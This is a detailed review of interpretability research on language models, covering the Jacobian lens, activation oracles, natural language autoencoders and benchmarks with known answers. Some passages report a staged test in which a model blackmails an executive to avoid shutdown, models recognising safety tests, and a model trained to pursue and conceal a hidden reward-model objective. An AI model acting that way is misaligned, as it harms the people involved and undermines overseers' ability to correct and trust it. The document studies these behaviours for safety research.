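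This result is partly built in, because the "Rugby" direction is defined as one that tends to make the model say "Rugby". Swapping a word that the model never says is more informative. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

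To test whether the "spider" direction works only because it overlaps with the direction for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the intermediate word before it computed the answer.

In another experiment, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next token of the copied sentence. The model's output contained nothing about arithmetic.

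The order of the words matches the order of the calculation, but this alone does not show that the model used "nine" to get "seven". There is more evidence for a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Opus 4.5 solved. The lens's top-ranked word was 21, then 42, and then 49 in successively later layers. Experiments that replaced activations showed that the same layers mattered for the calculation.

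### The word-like part of an activation

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so a sum of enough word directions can typically reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues pick out an especially word-like part of the activation by allowing only a few word directions, usually no more than 25, each with a positive strength. The sum closest to the activation is the activation's word-like part, which they call its J-space component. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method doesn't have to learn its directions, because they come from the vocabulary.

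In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active at once. They account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Most of what a layer holds therefore lies outside these directions.

This small part still has a large effect on answers. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model responded to a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the vector into a word-like part, made from 16 word directions, and a remainder. The word-like part accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They repeated the naming test with each part, and ran a similar test on two-step questions using vectors for the unspoken intermediate step.

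| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item in the top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Word-like part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-like part held fixed | no effect | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder worked mostly by changing the word-like part in later layers. When the researchers prevented this, the remainder had little or no effect.

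For the naming results, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, but a part with 6.5% of a vector's variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The 59% and 5% therefore measure how effective the two parts are at equal strength, not how much each contributes in ordinary use.

### An adjective without the word "adjective"

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model can use a property without the property's name appearing in the lens. They gave the model a short passage that ended where the grammar called for an adjective, and put one of two questions before it. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the lens's top ten words at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the model correctly answered "adjective", and related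 words appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage.

The same pattern held for past tense, dialect, register, tone and grammatical number. For example, the model continued a British-spelled passage with "colour", even though the lens listed the dialect's name at few or no positions. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents and uses the property in both versions, and that the question only affects whether the property's name enters the word-like part.

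The adjective test provides only behavioural evidence that the model uses a general adjective property. The researchers did not find an adjective direction and change it, so the model may have relied on several narrower properties that together favour adjectives.

The label may be missing because the lens lists the words that an activation makes more likely. A direction that stands for "an adjective comes next" should make thousands of adjectives slightly more likely, but it need not make the word "adjective" itself more likely. Tests on sparse autoencoders fit this explanation. Even in the best layer, only about 15% of the latents pointed clearly to a few words, not counting those that push the model towards the next token. The rest included many grammatical and bookkeeping features. One latent was active on the first digit of a page range in academic citations, but its top words in the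 lens were unrelated to page numbers.

A test with a probe gives more direct evidence that the lens can miss a property. The researchers took a probe direction that distinguishes past from present tense and removed its word-like part. Real past-tense sentences raised the activation along what remained by six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's list. In the reverse test, the prompt told the model to imagine that a sentence was in the past tense. Such instructions typically moved the property's name up the lens's list but hardly changed the probe's reading.

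In an experiment on line length, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, which requires some information about how many characters each line has. In one passage, the lens listed no numbers while the model did this, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the prompt asked for the line's length, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When the prompt asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. Results were similar across 11 passages.

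The lens can also list a word that the current task doesn't depend on. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language of a Spanish passage or simply continue it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and its word for "hello", from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have used other information about the language to do that.

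### Suppressing the word-like part

To test what the model needs the word-like part for, Gurnee and colleagues projected out the ten strongest word directions at every position in a text, across a range of layers. They did not remove directions for words among the ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt silent steps without preventing the model from giving its answer.

The intact model was almost always right on the two-step questions. Three versions of the suppression covered different ranges of layers, and the heaviest brought accuracy close to zero. In ordinary text, the suppression changed predictions much less at most positions, and the model remained fluent. Where predictions did change, the model often lost something it had inferred from the context. In one example, its prediction no longer reflected the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

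The researchers also tested 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 was nearly unaffected on sentiment classification, MMLU's multiple-choice questions, judging whether a sentence is acceptable, finding the odd one out and extracting an answer from a passage. It fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers, sonnets, two-step questions and the factual questions of TriviaQA. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive, but the TriviaQA result does not fit this well.

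The type of answer may explain part of the difference between tasks, as it did when Song and colleagues removed single layers. Most of the unaffected tasks require the model to choose an option or copy a phrase, while most of the badly affected ones require it to produce its own answer. But answer type can't be the whole explanation, because on GSM8K's school math problems the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps reduces the need to hold intermediate results internally.

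They also suppressed words of only one kind. In a staged test, the model worked as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". After they removed the directions for these and related words, the model wrote that the situation was a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model reasons in writing before it acts, so some of the effect may come from keeping it from writing such words, which would change everything it wrote afterwards.

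### What a readout can miss

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. Either these layers hold little that the model could put into words, or the lens misses it because an average effect through so many later layers is a poor guide. An experiment that did not use the lens gives evidence that something changes at this depth. The researchers fed the model a blend of the starting vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This does not show that the earlier layers lack content the model could put into words.

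The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it listed "blackmail" as the fragment "black" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. For longer words, Gurnee and colleagues tried another method, the template lens. They had a language model write passages that lead up to a chosen word, averaged the activations at the end of those passages, and compared the average with those for other words. Using this method to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes listed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

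Swaps sometimes fail even for single-token words. In a test with 16 kinds of question, they gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 cases. They succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101. Either the model handles small numbers outside the word-like part, or it represents them along different directions from the number words.

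A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of a large one. Suppose a later step in the cat detector outputs 1 when e + w exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise. For a photograph with both ears and whiskers, the derivative is 0 because lowering w from 1 to 0.99 changes nothing, yet lowering w to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Averaging over many texts helps if some are close to such a threshold, but the lens is still a first-order approximation.

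Finally, a list of words doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from the thought that spiders have eight legs, or from three unrelated thoughts. Several words may also come from a single concept. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also listed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens at once across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer.

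### Replications and criticism

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, highlight the adjective case as an example of the model bringing a property into the word-like part when the task requires it. They also suspect that the 25 active word directions represent fewer than 25 concepts, because several words may describe the same thing.

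Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he concludes that the lens finds something significant, but he regards its directions as approximations that will miss some concepts and give false positives. In some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. We would expect this if the direction for "France" worked mainly because it resembles the one for "Paris". He thinks such resemblance is unlikely to explain the main results, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the two kinds of swap took effect at different depths. He also infers from their comparison of variants that most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including effects on later tokens.

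*JLence*, one developer's reimplementation of the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, checks its derivatives against the measured effects of small changes and finds that they agree to within about 1 to 2%. This confirms that the code computes the right quantity, but it doesn't test whether the models use the words the code lists.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the word-like part to the "global workspace" of a theory of consciousness, but they do not claim that the model has experiences. The writer Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, calls the comparison unfalsifiable as a way to track consciousness. According to *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*, he also objects to the method because the logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and because the researchers chose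 the boundaries of the middle layers after seeing the results. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both points. The first applies mainly to reading the later layers, since the Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens in earlier ones and its directions had larger effects in the swap tests.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the averaging favours directions whose effects are similar across contexts and either grow through the layers or persist over many tokens. This preference may be weak, especially near the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the derivatives are large mainly between nearby positions and at a few particular positions elsewhere. It proposes building the lens from only the pairs of positions with the largest derivatives and treating the rest as noise. A property that affects the output only in certain contexts could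 then matter to the model but contribute little to the average.

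## Training a language model to describe activations

A lens can only list single words, so researchers have trained language models to take an activation as input and describe it in plain English sentences. This is difficult mainly because nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers are known from the original text. Natural language autoencoders are trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Both methods produce descriptions that mix real information with invented details.

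### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with further training in answering questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" after a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. If h is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder after its second block, and v is the activation to read, the oracle continues with

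h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

The added vector always has the same length as h, so the oracle can read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their model on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind were questions about instructions the original model had received, such as an instruction to adopt a certain personality. The second were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, the trained model had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, a task that requires no labelling.

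The oracles could sometimes report things that were not in the text. In one test, the original model had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a name. The oracles for open models found the person's favourite food or another attribute about 14% of the time, while untrained copies did so about 5% of the time. The models that had learned the facts answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, so the oracles missed most of what those models could report.

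The training data limits what an oracle learns. Every correct answer in it comes from the text, so an oracle can do well by recovering the text from the activation and reasoning from there. Suppose we ask whether a layer represents whiskers after the model has read "the cat purred". An oracle that recovers the word "cat" can answer yes by inferring that a cat has whiskers, even if the layer doesn't represent them.

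Researchers call this text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models and found that text inversion explained many apparent successes. The oracles' answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better training conversations and input from several layers and positions.

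The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of the question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had given its answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle produced a made-up reason about making a brand name memorable.

### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method using three copies of one language model. The target stays frozen and supplies the activations, the verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation.

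In the version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's starting vector. It then writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor sees only this description, inside another fixed prompt. It has no layers beyond the one that h came from, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training tries to make the following error small:

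L = average of |h − ĥ|²

The average covers many activations, each scaled to length 1, and the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. To report the result, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a system that always guesses the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

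A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target writes nonsense, because it was never trained to take a later layer's activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" there as it predicted the next words. For a text that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", the summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

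The two models then trained together without summaries. The reconstructor learned by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learned by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely, because gradients cannot pass back through a discrete choice of words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer wrote several descriptions of the same activation. If two of them led to errors of 0.2 and 0.4, training favoured the first. A penalty also kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

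The final FVE was 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, each at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Nothing in L requires the text to be readable, and in early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even though the FVE rose. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its parts or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

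### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. They took the activation of Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break after "grab it", before the model wrote any of the second line. The description mentioned a rabbit several times and suggested that the verse would end with one. It also included "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt.

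To find out whether the rabbit mattered, they edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original. Subtracting cancels any reconstruction error that the two have in common. They added this direction to the real activation at the line break only:

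h_new = h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the strength. In one run the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers count the steering as successful only about half of the time, because some lines partly broke down, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment shows that the reconstructor's direction can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the description correctly reported a plan, because the direction may simply make the new word more likely, as with the swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby". The earlier attribution graphs are independent evidence of a plan, although they came from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

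A second experiment reduces this problem because the edit did not name the new answer. The system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after steering with a random direction.

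Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer the weaker reading that the added direction may work like a new instruction in the prompt. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer rather than a belief about the reward. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

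### True themes and invented details

A description's claims about the text itself are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract such claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judge whether each was true. Claims about the theme, such as that a text concerned the records of the Joseon dynasty, were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention.

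Repetition is one of two signs that help separate true claims from false ones. The researchers compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Repetition doesn't prove a claim, though, because neighbouring activations hold much of the same information and could lead the verbalizer to the same wrong guess.

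The second sign is that deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but varied a lot between texts, so reconstruction is only a weak test of any single claim.

Outsiders can repeat such checks because Anthropic released autoencoders for several open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public site for trying two of them and asked for reliable tests that are hard to game. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders, for Qwen, Llama and two Gemma models, and found that between 76 and 93% of the claims in their descriptions contradicted the text or had no support in it. Yet a language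 model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

One text in the study gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the text involved someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two share some letters with Grizzell, so the description may have recovered part of the name.

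The percentages of unsupported claims may overstate how often the claims are wrong. An automated judge assigned the labels by comparing the claims only with the text, so it could count a correct report that the model was planning to write "rabbit" as unsupported. The invented names, however, are plainly wrong.

It is unclear whether more training makes fabricated claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders on open models using the same recipe and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges.

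Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check, because the text does not contain the answer. For example, some descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test when it had written nothing about being tested. Such descriptions became more common when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracks artificial wording would respond the same way. The descriptions reflect some difference between tests and ordinary use, but the experiments don't show whether that difference is a belief about being tested.

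A description can still suggest an explanation that other evidence confirms. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned that language long before the answer began, as though the user were not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

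### What the reconstruction test rewards

Training rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. Sviatoslav Chalnev made this point in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes a closely related method he developed independently in 2026. He trained it on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. His reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. The nearest match to a reconstruction in a pool of 1,000 activations was the original 95.7% of the time.

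The descriptions could identify an activation without being accurate. For a text where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. If the layer holds only "a female character gives away some objects" at that point, "Sarah" and "marbles" may allow as good a reconstruction as "Alice" and "apples". Training then does not favor the true names, but the model still produces names because it is in the habit of writing specific prose.

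In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one specific claim at a time in its descriptions with a false alternative. Only about 2% of 1,517 such changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test also missed most cases where the activation was known to encode a topic. The reconstruction seems to depend on the description's general meaning, since it stayed accurate after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words. Linear probes recovered the general topic about three times as well as specific facts, which suggests that many of the specifics were barely present in the layer.

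Descriptions can be almost entirely wrong and still allow good reconstruction. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, replaced the starting summaries for Qwen2.5-7B with implausible statements. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The reconstructor had evidently learned what the false statements stood for. Readable and plausible descriptions therefore depend heavily on the starting summaries, not just on the reconstruction test.

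Dingeto found a similar private code in small artificial tasks where the true content was known. Even without deliberately false summaries, the two models came to rely on certain false wording. When a separately trained reconstructor read the same text, its output depended on the true claims but hardly on that wording. Paraphrasing may not expose such a code, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false claim.

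Like an oracle, the verbalizer can also draw its own conclusions from text that it recovers. This makes a promising result in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, a writer's native language and the period of a book more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This held for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model did not report when asked directly, but the verbalizer may have inferred some of it.

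A description can also add true information without raising the reward. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that rules out (0, 1) and (0, −1) leaves only two possibilities. But these point in opposite directions, so any single guess of length 1 still has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the description.

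Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The reward depends on how well the description helps remove the noise. In the example, the noisy copy might leave right and up about equally likely, and the description would rule out up. On three open models, descriptions remained about as useful as before, while the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%.

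Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final phase of training, with a language model as judge, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of qualifications. The judge could check only claims about the text, so the reward did not directly favour true claims about the model's thinking.

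### What the description may miss

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. At an FVE of 0.75, the typical error is half the activation's typical distance from the average, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The missing information may include exact names and numbers, or properties that are hard to put into words. Some of it may be in the description, but in a form that the reconstructor did not use.

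The missing part may matter more than its share of the variance suggests, as the lens experiments showed for the word-like part of an activation. In the rhyme experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, but this did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The reconstruction may have lost something the model needed, or the plan may have depended on another layer or on several tokens.

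Comparisons with probes show that descriptions can leave out information that is easy to decode. Chalnev trained linear probes on activations from the last token of each text, then had a language model answer the same questions from the descriptions:

| Property | Linear probe | From the description |
|---|---|---|
| Sports news or not | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Positive or negative review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
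| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so the descriptions contained almost no reliable information about language. Chalnev had trained on English text only, and adding other languages raised that score to 78.5%. In an arithmetic test, the descriptions never gave the correct two-digit answer, although a probe could read the first digit every time.

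Longer training does not necessarily recover the missing information. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests over 500 training steps, and all of them improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and about how the model had reached an answer in mathematics, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that such details contribute little to reconstructing the activation, so the verbalizer gradually uses its limited space for other things.

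## Tests where the right answer is known

Researchers can directly check an interpretability method's answer only if they already know how the network works. They have built such networks by translating programs into weights and by training networks to follow a chosen algorithm. They have also planted a hidden objective in a language model and tried their methods on random networks that have learned nothing. These tests have exposed weaknesses that don't show up in the usual scores. But the networks with the clearest answers are the least like the ones people most want to understand.

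### Why an ordinary network can't settle the question

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a latent in a real cat detector. The latent is active in photographs with whiskers, and raising it makes the answer "cat" more likely. It may represent whiskers, or it may represent slit-shaped pupils if nearly every photograph that shows one also shows the other. Photographs that show only one of them could separate these two interpretations, but others would remain, and nobody has a list of the network's true features to check the result against. We would expect the right feature to have good reconstruction, a good description and successful steering, but a wrong one can have them too.

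The same problem affects circuits, the groups of parts that together carry out a task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers had mostly judged automatic circuit-finding methods against circuits worked out by hand, which may be wrong. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares working without known answers to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

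### Turning a program into a network

Tracr compiles readable programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers.

One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer writes a 1 for every "x" and a 0 for every other token into one dimension of the residual stream. An attention layer then averages these values over the positions so far and writes the result into another dimension. The stream's other 12 dimensions hold the input. Because each variable has its own place, researchers can check whether a method finds the right variable at the right layer.

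The main weakness of this test is that compiled networks are unusually tidy. Gupta and colleagues note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that no features are in superposition. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to translate compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced the exact program in more than 30% of cases, and more than 70% of its programs computed the same function as the original. This was possible because compiled weights have a simple form that ordinary trained weights lack.

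Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They left the compiled weights fixed and trained only the map between the old stream and the new one, to minimise

loss = output error + Σ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the original output of layer i and ĥᵢ is the compressed network's version. The program that counts "x" worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. At 8 dimensions, the network had dropped inputs it did not need, such as which other letter a token was, and had stored the position numbers along overlapping directions.

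Compression also changed how one network worked. The network, compiled from a program for sorting numbers, remained almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original network stored the place where each number should go as a list with a single 1, so that place 3 of 5 was (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed one seemed to store it as a single quantity. The program no longer described exactly how the network worked, even though the loss had penalised differences in the layers' outputs. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method.

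### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to follow the steps of compiled ones. The training copies intermediate values from one run into another, as in tests of causal abstraction, and penalises the network whenever its output differs from the algorithm's after the same swap. An earlier version of this training still let parts of the network with no role in the algorithm affect the output. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also copying activations in those parts and penalising any change in the output. The resulting weights are distributed much more like ordinary trained weights than Tracr's are.

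A comparison of methods for finding circuits used 16 of the 86 networks in one benchmark. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts it can mask. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier tests, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which of the two methods was better. A fast gradient-based method called edge attribution patching did poorly, but a refined version of it did about as well as ACDC.

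This ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. The gradients in the benchmark's networks were very small, possibly because of the special training, and this could have put some of the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The answer key is also somewhat uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the intended circuit mattered, but when they set activations to zero, parts outside it mattered too. Either the intended circuits are not quite complete, or zeroing caused damage of its own, as it does with the constant unit c in the cat detector.

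Each network is also very small and performs only one task. It has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders, so Gupta and colleagues did not include them. A method that fails on such easy cases is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success is only weak evidence that it will.

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what it does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language model agents can do this. They gave agents 84 of the benchmark's circuits, with a total of 163 parts. For each part, an agent observed the activations, proposed a function, and tested the proposal by intervening. It then assigned the part one of five general roles and described what the part did. The agent also worked out the task of the whole circuit.

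| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts assigned the right role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

Assigning every part the most common role would have scored 44%. The agents were better at naming the task than at describing the parts, perhaps because they could guess the task from the example inputs and outputs they also saw. The stronger models usually proposed functions that fitted their observations. They went wrong more often when testing those proposals, through incomplete plans, code that failed, or proposals they left unresolved.

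Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. The best agent explained 8 of the 10 parts correctly. However, other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the agents may have remembered some of it. The benchmark's custom-made circuits reduce that risk.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A random network provides a different kind of known answer. It contains no learned features, so any that a method reports must have another source. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues had put random values in the autoencoder rather than in the network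 it was meant to explain.

Both groups scored latents by how well a language model could predict what activates them from a short description. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores from the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model in which every occurrence of a word, such as "cat", started from a new random vector. The scores fell almost to chance, so they do measure something, but it can be present without any training. In an ordinary random network, "cat" always starts from the same vector, and the random layers mix it in a fixed way. An autoencoder can find a direction for "cat" in the result even though the network is useless at predicting text.

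The latents did differ in another respect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on each token. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to stay low. Entropy is only an indirect sign of abstraction, though, since the control with changing word vectors also had high values.

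These results show that a high average score does not prove that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They do not show that the latents of trained networks are illusions. Even in a random network, a "cat" latent correctly identifies information that is there, but that information does not come from training. The outcome also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. They suggest that a rare word often coincides with a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

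Tests of cause and effect need the same control, because Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible enough map can match an algorithm even to a random network.

### A model with a planted objective

Compiled programs and networks with random weights are very different from the models that companies release. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, even if users did not want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during ordinary training.

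To plant the objective, researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and against advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

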